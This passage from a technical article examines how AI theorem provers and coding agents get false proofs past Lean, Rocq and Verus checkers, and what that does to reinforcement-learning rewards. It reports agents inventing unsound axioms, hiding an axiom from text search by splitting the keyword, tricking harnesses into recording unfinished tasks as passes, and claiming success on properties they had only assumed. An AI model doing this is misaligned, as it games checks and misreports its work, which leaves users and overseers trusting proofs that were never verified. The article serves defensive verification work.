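The author wants the model to define `double` correctly. But `quadruple` calls `double`, so it also depends on `sorry`, and SafeVerify lets the model change the body of `quadruple` too. The model can make `double` always return 0, redefine `quadruple` as `4 * n`, and prove the theorem in one step. SafeVerify's documentation describes this exception and suggests that authors write `quadruple` so that it takes `double` as an input.

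Carneiro looked through SafeVerify at Rute's request and thought it was pretty good, but found that it does not recheck imported files. If someone submits several files, one can contain malformed declarations that another imports. An imported file can also contain code that runs as soon as Lean loads it. GasStationManager had designed the tool for single-file submissions with trusted libraries, where these problems do not arise.

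Carneiro also disliked writing the target theorem with `sorry`, because a careless setup could let the model prove the theorem by citing the unfinished version. He preferred to state the goal as a definition:

```
def Goal : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n
theorem answer : Goal := fun _ => rfl
```

The kernel then checks directly that `answer` proves the trusted `Goal`. Rute replied that people do not usually train models or mark homework in this format, and that it is awkward when a task requires both a definition and a theorem about it. Carneiro agreed that the format was not great and handled universe levels badly.

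Comparator, the strictest check in Lean's manual, also starts from a trusted file containing the statement. It builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof in a simple format. Outside the sandbox, it validates the exported file, replays the proof and compares the statement with the trusted one. SafeVerify leaves users to set up their own sandbox.

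According to the earlier edition of the manual, comparator used only Lean's official kernel. In the current edition, comparator also supports nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, so a bug in one kernel need not lead to a false proof being accepted. The manual recommends comparator for high-risk uses such as prize competitions and, in the current edition, "unaligned AI". Users must still trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator's own code, and whoever wrote the theorem statement to have written the right one.

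### The full acceptance rule

Together, these checks give an acceptance rule for a theorem T:

```
accept T if
  Lean reports no errors, and
  the replayed environment contains a theorem named T, and
  its type equals the type of T in the trusted file, and
  every axiom it uses is in the permitted set
```

Each of the four conditions rules out a proof that could otherwise pass:

- **No errors.** In Lean 4.19, the theorem `broken` had the right name and type, and its axiom list was empty. Only the log gave it away to a program that had not replayed the file.
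- **The theorem exists.** DeepSeek's silent `apply?` proofs caused no errors in Lean 4.9, but the theorems were missing from the environment.
- **The statement matches.** `odd_sum` compiles, exists and uses no forbidden axiom, but it is a theorem about multiplication.
- **The axioms are permitted.** A theorem that cites a declared axiom of `False` meets all the other conditions.

Replay is also necessary, because without it a proof that skipped the kernel could meet all four conditions. The rule allows `sorry` warnings in the log. If a model abandons a lemma with `sorry` and then proves the theorem another way, the proof is still complete, and the theorem's axiom list will be clean. SafeVerify is stricter because it checks the axioms of every theorem in the submission.

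The table below compares the checks on the cases discussed so far. The source scan bans `sorry`, `admit` and `axiom`, the warning check rejects a `sorry` warning anywhere in the submitted file's log, and the whitelist check requires Lean to print an axiom list. The `opaque` row covers a task that asks for a definition.

| Case | Source scan | `sorry` warning | Axiom whitelist | Replay alone | SafeVerify |
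|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal `sorry` | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| `sorry` in a helper lemma in the same file | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Silent `apply?` in Lean 4.9 | Missed | Missed | Caught: unknown constant | Missed | Caught: not found |
| Axiom declared in the file | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Axiom in an imported file | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
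| `opaque` in place of a `def` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught: wrong kind |
| Missing theorem | Missed | Missed | Caught: unknown constant | Missed | Caught: not found |
| Changed meaning of `+` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught: wrong type |
| False theorem added without the kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Replay alone misses almost every case in the table, but it is necessary for the last one. It also gives the axiom search an environment that the kernel has checked.

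Chris Bailey raised the remaining objection in Rute's thread, arguing that replaying a full environment suits an important published result but is too slow for a training loop, and that AI developers would choose their own compromises. Rute suggested reusing compiled libraries that the model cannot change and replaying only the new file, which SafeVerify already does by default. This avoids rechecking Mathlib on every attempt at a short proof that imports it, and a developer can save the full replay for final results.

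## Rewards and training data when a placeholder gets through

A developer who uses only a fast check during training risks accepting some false proofs. Training on a false proof makes the model more likely to write another of the same kind, which the same check will also accept. A false proof accepted during evaluation makes the score wrong by one problem, but anyone who has the proofs can recheck them and correct the score.

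### One false proof among eight attempts

Many provers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at the same theorem, and the algorithm compares their rewards. As Kim and Yun set it out, each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

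Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem it cannot prove. Seven fail and receive a reward of 0, but the eighth contains a placeholder that the check misses, so it receives a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Normalizing by these gives the false proof an advantage of about +2.65 and each failed attempt an advantage of about −0.38.

If four of the other seven attempts are real proofs, the mean reward rises to 0.625, and all five accepted proofs get an advantage of about +0.77. Training still reinforces the false proof, but less than a third as strongly. In general, if k of n attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each accepted attempt has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). The push towards a false proof is therefore strongest on theorems that the model cannot prove, and it grows with the size of the group. With 32 attempts, a lone false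 proof would get about +5.57. GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model, but the same trick can earn the same advantage in the next batch.

If the check catches the placeholder and no other attempt succeeds, all eight rewards are 0. No attempt is better than the average, so the group produces no update.

Some pipelines leave out groups whose rewards are all the same. Tan, whose Dafny models also made eight attempts per problem, used a variant called DAPO that keeps a group only if its rewards differ. Under this rule, a missed placeholder also brings into training a problem that would otherwise have contributed nothing.

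The effect could be worse when a model also writes the problems. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a prover together with a second model that combines existing problems into harder ones. Leaving aside a deduction for altered statements, the second model earns 1 − p, where p is the share of the prover's 16 attempts that pass. If none passes, it earns 0, because the problem may be impossible. A single undetected placeholder would make p equal to 1/16 and raise the reward from 0 to 0.94, the highest value the formula allows. Training would then reward the second model for writing impossible problems and the prover for faking their solutions.

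### False proofs as training data

In expert iteration, accepted proofs also become training data for the model's next version. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover that the Chinese company Meituan trained with this method. The team kept only the proofs that passed two checks.

If a developer repairs the checker, the trick stops earning rewards at once, but old false proofs stay in the dataset until someone removes them. These proofs may also be concentrated among the hardest theorems. Suppose a model writes a placeholder that the checker misses once in 10,000 attempts, and makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 theorems that it cannot prove. It will produce about 32 false proofs, and the dataset will contain no real proofs of those theorems. A developer who favours difficult problems would select the false proofs disproportionately often.

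Projects also reuse each other's datasets. Kim and Yun fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 500,000 proofs from STP, an existing collection of 3.26 million, before starting reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that STP contains placeholders. But rerunning the collection in Kim and Yun's setup might not have revealed placeholders left by `apply?`, because they checked proofs with a release candidate of Lean 4.9.0, the version with the silent `apply?` bug.

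### Zero, penalty or removal

When a checker finds a placeholder in an attempt, the developer can score the attempt 0 like any other failure, give it a negative reward, or drop it before computing the advantages. The table compares these choices for a group of eight attempts, with −1 as the negative reward.

| Treatment of the placeholder | No real proofs in the group | Four real proofs in the group |
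|---|---|---|
| Missed, reward 1 | Placeholder +2.65, failures −0.38 | Placeholder and real proofs +0.77, failures −1.29 |
| Caught, reward 0 | No update | Real proofs +1.00, placeholder and failures −1.00 |
| Caught, reward −1 | Placeholder −2.65, failures +0.38 | Real proofs +0.90, failures −0.54, placeholder −1.98 |
| Caught and dropped | No update | Real proofs +0.87, failures −1.15 |

A reward of 0 discourages placeholders only if another attempt earns a higher reward. A penalty discourages them even on theorems the model cannot prove, but it also mildly reinforces the seven failed attempts simply because they contain no placeholder.

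The size of the penalty matters less than one might expect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Tan gave a program 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 if it used a forbidden device such as `assume false`, which works in Dafny much as a false axiom does in Lean. If seven attempts score 0.1 and one scores 0, the attempt using the forbidden device gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would with a penalty of −1.

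The same division can cancel a penalty that is too mild. In GAR, a proof that passes after the prover has altered the theorem statement earns 0.5 instead of 1. If it is the only success in its group, its advantage is the same as with a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues also leave out statements that the prover solves in more than half of its attempts. Assuming failed proofs earn 0, the average reward in any remaining group with an altered proof is below 0.5, so the altered proof always gets a positive advantage.

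Wang and colleagues kept the penalty mild because they feared that a strict ban would suppress the prover's useful self-correction. The share of proofs with altered statements rose from 43% to 74% during training without the penalty, but stayed under 40% with it, which is still high. There is less reason to be lenient with placeholders, since a finished proof never needs one.

The most useful measurements comparing penalties with dropping come from programming rather than theorem proving. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole: the model could overwrite the function that tested its answers. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without any safeguard, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of them.

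With a monitor that identified every exploit correctly, penalties kept the final exploitation rate near 0%, and dropping the flagged answers kept it at 0.9%. With less accurate monitors, penalties again prevented more cheating, but they reduced programming ability more because they also penalized honest answers. Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and one with penalties. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied a lot between them.

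In the penalty run that failed, the monitor missed 10% of exploits. A caught exploit kept 0.5 for correct formatting, as most wrong answers did, and a missed one earned 3.5. Exploits therefore earned 0.8 on average, and training continued to favour them. If a prover earns 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for an ordinary failure, and a check catches a share c of placeholders, the penalty for a caught placeholder would have to exceed (1 − c)/c to make placeholders worth less than ordinary failures on average. For a check that catches 90%, that is about 0.11.

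This calculation assumes that the check misses placeholders at random, which describes Lean poorly. A literal `sorry` normally produces a warning every time, whereas DeepSeek's combination of `apply?` and a stray universe level never did. Penalizing `sorry` doesn't deter that combination, and could leave it as the only kind of placeholder that earns reward. However, an axiom whitelist that suits the task should rarely reject a complete proof, so the main drawback of penalties in the programming experiments would be small here.

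If the checker always misses a certain placeholder, the developer has to repair the checker, then recheck the stored proofs, delete the false ones, and go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on them. The LongCat team did something similar after its prover exploited the reward during reinforcement learning, and resumed the run from step 80.

### A proposal for imperfect checkers

Ten days after DeepSeek's announcement, GasStationManager's *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) proposed designing training on the assumption that the checker has bugs. Otherwise, developers would constantly have to fix new bugs as their own provers learned to exploit them.

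One suggestion was to add canaries, theorems known to be false, to the training set. If the prover "proves" one, the checker is faulty. A theorem paired with its negation would serve the same purpose. GasStationManager worried that discarding the models caught this way might leave only those that had learned to avoid the canaries.

Jason Rute objected that a language model may not seriously try to prove an obviously false statement, so the false statements would have to look plausible. He also suspected that DeepSeek's model might have "thought" its use of `apply?` was a legitimate step.

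Canaries would also be slow to catch a rare trick. If they make up 1% of a batch of 1,024 attempts, and the prover writes an undetected placeholder once in 10,000 attempts, the first alarm would take about 1,000 batches on average. By then the prover would have produced about 100 false proofs of ordinary theorems. The alarm should come sooner in practice, because training makes the trick more common. The training program must exclude canaries from its updates, or the false proof that sets off the alarm will receive a large advantage.

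GasStationManager also proposed a second language model that would judge each proof without access to Lean and be rewarded in training for reporting its confidence honestly. Two weeks later, GasStationManager tried a simple version using two existing models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without special training. Both identified the `apply?` in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof as a problem, but both also rejected DeepSeek's valid proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221`. Thomas Zhu found that o3 had invented several errors in the false proof and that Claude had missed real ones.

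When GasStationManager asked only whether the intermediate claims in the two proofs were true, the models answered yes for both, even though the false proof's main intermediate claim is false as written. Such models could help a person decide which proofs to inspect, but they would be a poor source of rewards.

Rute doubted that developers would always face new bugs. He thought they could reduce the code they had to trust to a small, heavily inspected core. He proposed instead that they run a fast check of axioms and statements in the training loop and a stricter check periodically. The stricter check would let developers estimate what Tan calls the hack rate, the share of accepted outputs that fail a stricter test.

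GasStationManager agreed that better checkers were needed, but pointed out that some users need to trust more than the kernel. SafeVerify had flagged 11 of the miniF2F proofs from another prover, Kimina-Prover, because they used `native_decide`, which relies on the compiler. Current training also gives models an incentive to break the checker and not report it. The two proposals are compatible, but Rute's seems more urgent because his checks would have stopped DeepSeek's false proofs on the first attempt.

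### Placeholders with a purpose

The LongCat team, like DeepSeek, uses `sorry` to break up hard theorems. When its prover fails to write a whole proof, a second model writes a sketch that proves the theorem from unproved helper lemmas. A very short sketch might look like this:

```
theorem part (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
theorem whole (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * 5 :=
  dvd_mul_of_dvd_left (part n) 5
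```

The first theorem is that 2 divides n(n + 1), and the second uses this without proving it. The prover then has to replace the `sorry`.

The LongCat checker separates complete from incomplete proofs, as the Kimina Lean Server does. It returns FAIL if there was an error, SORRY if the code compiled with something left unproved, and PASS if it compiled with nothing left unproved. The team requires SORRY for a newly translated theorem statement and for a sketch, but PASS for a finished proof.

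A sketch can satisfy the SORRY rule without being useful. Its only helper lemma could restate the theorem, and its main proof could cite that lemma. The prover would still have to prove the lemma, so this would not create a false proof, but the sketching model might learn to write more sketches like it.

*Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) describes ProD-RL, a method that trains a model to propose lemmas and prove them separately in Isabelle. The method discards any example in which a lemma directly implies the theorem, and it removes lemmas that the proof does not need.

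ProD-RL tests each proof in two stages. The training program first gives every proposed lemma a fake proof by `sorry`, so Isabelle lets the rest of the proof use the lemma as a fact. If the rest works, the proof is locally correct. It is globally correct, and earns a reward of 1, only if the model has also proved all the lemmas. A correct lemma earns its own reward even if the theorem that needed it remains unproved.

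Proofs with unproved lemmas can still influence training. A second predictor estimates how likely the model is to prove each lemma, and the program multiplies these estimates to weight each locally correct proof. With two lemmas estimated at 0.9 and 0.5, the weight is 0.45, before a further reduction for length. A lemma that looks impossible to prove brings the weight close to 0. If the checker accepted placeholders as proofs of lemmas, the predictor would overestimate these chances, and proofs that rely on bad lemmas would get too much weight.

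This method raised the share of theorems proved on the main test set from 40.8% to 45.5%. It is safe only if the training program alone can insert `sorry`, because otherwise a gap left by the model would look like a deliberate one.

### Partial credit

Rewards for individual tactics need a rule for `sorry` as well. In a failed proof, Kim and Yun give −0.05 to each tactic before the first error, and −0.1 to the tactic with the error and every tactic after it. They don't say how they treat a `sorry`, which raises no error.

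Suppose the verifier rejects proofs with placeholders, but the tactic scores depend only on errors. A ten-tactic proof that goes wrong at the fourth step gets a total of −0.85. If the model writes `sorry` at that step and the remaining tactics raise no errors, the total is −0.5. Neither attempt earns a positive score, but giving up scores higher than trying a tactic that fails.

The obvious correction is to treat the `sorry` as the first error. Kim and Yun's justification supports this, since they interpret the tactic scores as a rough guide to the chance that the proof so far can become valid, and adding tactics can't make a proof valid once it contains a `sorry`. The program would have to check each tactic for placeholders, as Pantograph does during a proof search. The correction would be too harsh for sketches, since the steps after a placeholder may be good reasoning from an unproved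 lemma.

Models can also learn to earn partial credit without completing the task. Tan found that the 0.1 reward for programs that compiled led the model towards templates that compiled but did not verify.

### Filters in training papers

The table lists acceptance rules from training papers from 2025 and 2026. It also includes a further paper, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which describes a prover that receives Lean's error messages and tries again. All the models write Lean except Tan's, which write Dafny.

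| Paper | Stated condition for success | Placeholders | Declared axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | "Verified as correct" | Rejected through warnings, by Xin's account | Not specified in the condition |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Compilation and verification succeed, warnings ignored | Unclear | Not specified in the condition |
| *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, 2025 | Compilation succeeds, with a separate reward for format | Unclear | Not specified in the condition |
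| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Lean verifier accepts, with a deduction for altered statements | Unclear | Not specified in the condition |
| Kim and Yun, 2026 | Lean verifier accepts within 15 seconds | Unclear | Not specified in the condition |
| LongCat team, 2026 | PASS verdict and a legality check | Rejected | Rejected if the model created them |
| Tan, 2026 | Program compiles, verifies and keeps its specification | `assume false` and `{:verify false}` rejected | Covered only by the ban on `assume false` |

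"Unclear" does not mean that the developers accepted placeholders, because they may have used a filter that they considered too obvious to mention.

The LongCat team gives the most explicit rule for Lean. Its legality check parses the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees and compares them, which also catches altered theorems. The team wrote its own lightweight parser, so the check works on the text of the proof instead of the declarations that Lean stores. It can find an axiom that the model declares openly, but could miss one that code in the file adds directly to Lean's environment.

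## Agents that write whole Lean and Rocq files, late 2025 and 2026

Most of the provers covered so far complete a single proof or write a single file. A general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, works on a whole project. It reads, edits and creates files, writing lemmas and definitions as it goes. It runs Lean or Rocq, looks at the errors and tries again, sometimes for hours.

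A declared axiom is easy to spot in a ten-line proof. In a project with forty files, an agent can put an `axiom` or an `Admitted` lemma in a helper file, use it in a second file, and cite the second file in a short main proof that looks complete. Reading or searching the main file will not reveal the gap, but listing the axioms that the main theorem depends on will.

Agents also write a closing message about what they have done. The system described in *RAIN* (2026), which proves theorems in Rocq software projects, ignores this message because it does not show that the target file contains a complete, checked proof.

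### The December 2025 SafeVerify failures

Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, counted Lean solutions by coding agents that compiled without `sorry`, then ran SafeVerify on them:

| Model | Compiled without `sorry` | Passed SafeVerify | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 |

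Patel did not say whether the three models attempted the same problems, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. A separate breakdown for Opus 4.5 covers 50 problems from each of six datasets. It shows 21 failures among 139 compiled solutions, and 11 of the 21 were on miniF2F.

Most of the failures came from `native_decide`, the tactic that runs a calculation as compiled code. One solution used it to check that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, which is easy to prove in Lean without it. Another used it for a 1990 Putnam problem about counting the pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} that meet a certain condition. The whole proof was a single call to `native_decide`, which tested all of the roughly one million pairs.

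Patel considered the second use unfair, since Putnam contestants cannot solve a problem by brute force. But he had never heard of `native_decide` and had not told the models to avoid it, so these solutions broke SafeVerify's rules without disobeying him. The error message he posted listed an unknown declaration that `native_decide` had created, with no mention of a forbidden axiom.

Declared axioms explain only a few of the failures. Patel wrote that Sonnet 4.5 occasionally introduced axioms despite being told not to. He gave no count, but axioms can account for at most six of Sonnet's failures, since it had six in the table.

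SafeVerify may also have rejected some correct proofs. Jason Rute warned in the same discussion that such tools can reject a solution over trivial differences, and Eric Wieser added that identical text in two files can produce different stored declarations. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Axiom Math's online Lean service, reports a later test on 1,000 real requests in which SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that both AXLE and comparator accepted. All seven involved private helper declarations, whose stored names include the name of their file. SafeVerify searched the submission for the names from the target file and reported them missing.

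### Axioms that agents invented

The best count of invented axioms comes from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), which used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, rather than Lean or Rocq. A call to `admit()` in Verus works much like `sorry`. Some of these calls are meant to stay, because the project's trusted axioms are unproved lemmas whose names begin with `axiom_`.

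CryptoProver is a program that gives tasks to a coding agent and checks the results. Its developers tested an early version on Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. They replaced every existing proof with `admit()`, which left 1,178 proofs to write. After 24 runs that took 52 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's verification conditions.

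A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. All but one were invalid, meaning that the claimed property was false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others. The agent had treated the verifier's output for individual targets as evidence of success, but that output showed neither problem.

The invented axioms made claims about a program's outputs without tying those outputs to its inputs. A simplified axiom with the same fault might look like this:

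```
proof fn axiom_sum(a: nat, b: nat, out: nat)
    ensures out == a + b
{ admit(); }
```

The axiom doesn't require `out` to be the result of an addition, although the variable's name suggests that. It applies to any three numbers, so with 1, 1 and 5 it gives 5 = 2. A correct version needs a precondition that `out` is what the program returned for `a` and `b`.

In a fresh session, the same model found and proved corrected versions of all 11 assumed properties for $45, so difficulty was not why the agent had assumed them. Sun and colleagues blame long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record, and every fabrication they traced came from a long session. But the corrected statements also included preconditions that the originals lacked, so the rerun does not show how much the fresh session helped.

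The early version of CryptoProver banned changing the specification, adding axioms, and breaking other modules. A program enforced the first ban, which held through all 451 rounds of work. The other two appeared only in the agent's instructions, and the agent broke both. CryptoProver now records the axioms at the start of a task and fails any round that adds one.

This campaign involved no training. It shows that an agent can invent axioms while it works, but not whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to do so.

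The company Math Inc. published FormalQualBench, a set of Lean theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. According to Xin and colleagues, Codex and another coding agent, OpenCode, submitted solutions that used workarounds in the elaborator to pass an ordinary build. In one submission, for the Banach–Stone theorem in functional analysis, the agent hid an axiom from text searches by joining the strings "ax" and "iom" and having Lean run the result as a command. It then used the axiom to close the goal.

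The word "axiom" never appears in that file, so a source scan would miss the new axiom. AXLE rejects the submission because the theorem's axiom list includes it. This case looks the most like deception of those here, because splitting the keyword has no mathematical purpose and its obvious effect is to get past a text search.

There is less detail about Rocq. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that agents tested in Rocq and Lean sometimes tried to trick the test program into recording an unfinished task as a success. These reports are too few, and differ too much in what they count, to show how often agents declare axioms.

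### Proving a theorem from a published result

Mathematicians cite published theorems all the time, and an agent may have a good reason to do the same. Suppose a user asks for a proof that twice a positive cube is never a cube, which amounts to saying that the cube root of 2 is irrational. The agent recalls Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and writes:

```
axiom flt (n a b c : Nat) (hn : 2 < n)
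    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem target (p q : Nat) (hq : 0 < q) :
    q ^ 3 + q ^ 3 ≠ p ^ 3 :=
  flt 3 q q p (by decide) hq hq
```

The axiom `flt` states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never an nth power when a and b are positive and n is greater than 2. The proof applies it with n = 3 and a = b = q. Lean accepts the file without a warning, and `#print axioms target` lists `flt`.

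If the agent tells the user that the result follows from Fermat's Last Theorem, which it has assumed, it has honestly reported a conditional result. If it says that Lean has fully verified the theorem, the claim is false. A message such as "the file compiles and contains no `sorry`" is harder to classify because it is true but would lead most users to the wrong conclusion.

The agent can make the assumption harder to miss by putting it in the theorem's statement:

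```
def FLT : Prop := ∀ n a b c : Nat,
  2 < n → 0 < a → 0 < b → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem target_if (flt : FLT) (p q : Nat) (hq : 0 < q) :
    q ^ 3 + q ^ 3 ≠ p ^ 3 :=
  flt 3 q q p (by decide) hq hq
```

The proof is the same, but Fermat's Last Theorem is now a premise and no longer appears in the axiom list. Anyone using `target_if` has to supply a proof of `FLT` first. This version is still a theorem even if the premise later turns out to be false.

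Neither version completes the original task. SafeVerify, with its usual whitelist, would reject the first because of the axiom and the second because its statement differs from the target. The assumption was unnecessary, since the irrationality of the cube root of 2 has a short elementary proof.

An agent can cite a famous theorem and still copy it incorrectly. If the agent had written `1 < n` instead of `2 < n` in Fermat's Last Theorem, the axiom would also cover squares. It would then imply that 3² + 4² is not 5², although both equal 25, and the file could prove anything. Someone therefore has to compare each assumed theorem with its source, including any easily missed conditions.

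By these standards, CryptoProver's agent falsely claimed proof, whatever the cause, because it reported success on properties it had assumed. Sonnet 4.5 disobeyed its instructions in Patel's tests, but Patel did not report whether it told the user about the axioms.

### Standards for unsolved problems

Whether a proof is full or conditional matters most when nobody knows if the theorem is true. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that amateurs, professional mathematicians outside their specialty, and AI companies had begun to offer Lean files as evidence for new theorems. In his view, the Lean community had no clear guidance on what requirements such a file must meet.

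Rute did not want to rule out axioms entirely, since a proof might isolate one important earlier result that is too hard to formalize. But he thought that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust" and that readers would soon stop finding the proof worth their time. The doubling is a figure of speech, but each new axiom does add a statement that people must check by hand.

He asked for better documentation, more testing of comparator, and challenge files for well-known open problems. A challenge file works like SafeVerify's target file and would give everyone the same statement to prove. Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and see either a congratulatory message or the first problem found, such as a nonstandard axiom.

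Other participants doubted how much this would help. Kevin Buzzard expected that cranks would ignore the guidance and believe their language model. Timothy Chow pointed out that a famous conjecture is an easier case than a preprint that relies on Lean for a technical lemma. A referee for such a preprint has to establish that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and nobody will have prepared a challenge file for it.

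Boris Alexeev thought that wrong statements were the biggest problem when nobody was trying to cheat. He also admitted that he had posted proofs without realizing they used `native_decide`. People can't disclose an assumption they don't know they have made, which is another reason to distinguish a failure to disclose from deception.

In December 2025, Rute believed that exploits of Lean had been rare so far. He was more concerned about being prepared for them, and gave the example of contradictory variables declared before a theorem. A `variable` line higher up in a file can add a premise to later theorems without appearing in their text, but comparing the full statements would expose the added premise.

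### Checking a large generated project

A few months earlier, Math Inc's agent Gauss had produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, asked how to verify such a project. He liked SafeVerify, but it trusts imported files, and the agent writes many of those in a generated project.

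Mario Carneiro explained that a checker can handle the files separately. For each file, lean4checker establishes that the contents are correct if the imports are. Once it has done this for every file, down to libraries that someone has already checked, the whole project is correct. Rute then proposed this procedure:

1. Trace the main theorem and all the definitions that its statement uses.
2. Generate a template project that contains only these, with `sorry` for every proof.
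3. Read the template by hand.
4. Run lean4checker on the full project.
5. Use SafeVerify or a similar tool to compare each template file with the finished version.

With this procedure, a person only has to read the template, which can be much shorter than the project. The statement Gauss proved used just one definition from outside Mathlib.

Reading the template is harder when the agent has written many of the definitions. A bad definition can make a theorem trivial without using any axiom. Rute suggested testing each definition with small theorems that together allow only the intended meaning, as contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalization project, had done. An AI system could write the proofs of these tests, because Lean would check them.

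A declaration in one file can also change the meaning of statements elsewhere. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified Lean projects, gives an example involving `Float`, Lean's type for decimal numbers. Lean normally compares these numbers using a standard-library rule with a priority of around 1,000. If an agent declares another rule with priority 2,000, Lean uses the agent's rule throughout the project, including in specifications the agent never edited.

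### What benchmarks and proof services accept

The table summarizes the stated rules of several systems that check agents' work. It also includes *ProofCoder* (2026) and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), both of which describe agents that prove software correct in Rocq.

| System | Rule on placeholders and axioms | Protection of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| *Vero*, Lean | Only the three standard axioms | Restores everything outside the regions the agent may edit |
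| AXLE's `verify_proof`, Lean | No `sorry`, only the three standard axioms | Compares types with a separate statement file |
| *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, for single proofs | Bans `Axiom`, `Parameter`, `admit` and `Admitted`, then checks `Print Assumptions` against a list | Text before the proof must stay unchanged, with no new imports |
| *RAIN*, Rocq | Searches the target file for proof-skipping commands and the project for new axioms | Rejects a proof of a different theorem |
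| *ProofCoder*, Rocq | Bans `admit` and commands that set goals aside | The agent submits only tactics |
| *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Rocq | Bans `admit` and `Admitted` | Includes a check that the lemmas are covered |
| CryptoProver, Verus | No `admit()` outside the trusted axioms, and no new axioms | Compares the specification with a saved copy |

*RAIN* and CryptoProver compare the finished project with the original instead of checking against a fixed list of axioms. This suits software projects, which often have legitimate axioms of their own. But a false axiom already in the project would pass, as `skip_axiom` would have in the Graph2Tac tests.

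*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* claims that no unverified proof can leave its system because the kernel determines which proofs are correct. But the kernel would accept a proof that relies on a newly declared `Axiom`, so the claim holds only if some other check stops the agent from adding one.

A strict rule can greatly change a benchmark score even when the agent has assumed nothing false. In one part of *Vero*'s results, 28 of 53 specifications failed because the agent tested every case in a finite range without producing a proof that the kernel could check. The claims were true and the tactic was legitimate Lean. *Vero* reports these failures separately from specifications that the agent did not attempt.

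Under the rules in LeanEval's *Lean Eval*, Lean's own formalization leaderboard counts a problem as solved if and only if comparator accepts the solution, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda must approve the proof. Each problem has a trusted comparator configuration file. The sample configuration in Comparator's documentation lists the three standard axioms as permitted.

Agents may submit any number of helper files, but they cannot change that configuration. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, the service copies only the agent's submission files into a clean version of the problem. An agent could still declare an axiom in a helper file, but it could not add the axiom to the permitted list.

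In late November 2026, LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* ranked Axiom Math's prover first, with 264 problems solved. The leaderboard does not measure how readable or reusable a proof is, and it has no separate category for conditional results. A proof that assumes a correctly stated published theorem without proving it therefore scores the same as no proof, unless the problem permits that theorem as an axiom.

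George Tsoukalas had checked DeepSeek's proofs for PutnamBench with SafeVerify, which by default permits only the three standard axioms. In the December discussion that Patel started, Rute suggested that Tsoukalas also try comparator on new submissions, partly to learn how often it rejects correct proofs.

AXLE uses a weaker check to run faster. Its `verify_proof` tool does not replay declarations through the kernel, so it would accept a false theorem that a file added directly to the environment. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend a stricter checker for hostile code. On their 1,000 requests, the median time was 0.97 seconds for AXLE, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for comparator.

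AXLE and comparator agreed on all 938 requests that comparator finished within ten minutes. Both tools rejected 880 of these, so only the other 58 could have exposed a false proof that AXLE accepted. With no errors in 58 cases, the true error rate among proofs AXLE accepts could still be as high as about 5%. Comparator timed out on the remaining 62 requests, which were among the heaviest.

AXLE's public service does not generally support multi-file projects. Someone has to build and register a custom project in advance, and `verify_proof` then trusts its files as part of the environment. If an agent wrote the project from scratch, those files need a separate kernel replay.

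## An axiom audit of every accepted proof, August 2026

Researchers who publish a prover's score rarely publish the axioms behind each accepted proof. In an August 2026 preprint mainly about a new search method, Vamshi and Yang of the University of Maryland checked the axioms behind every accepted proof. They found that up to 44% of one model's apparent successes on PutnamBench relied on placeholders.

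### Three provers and two methods

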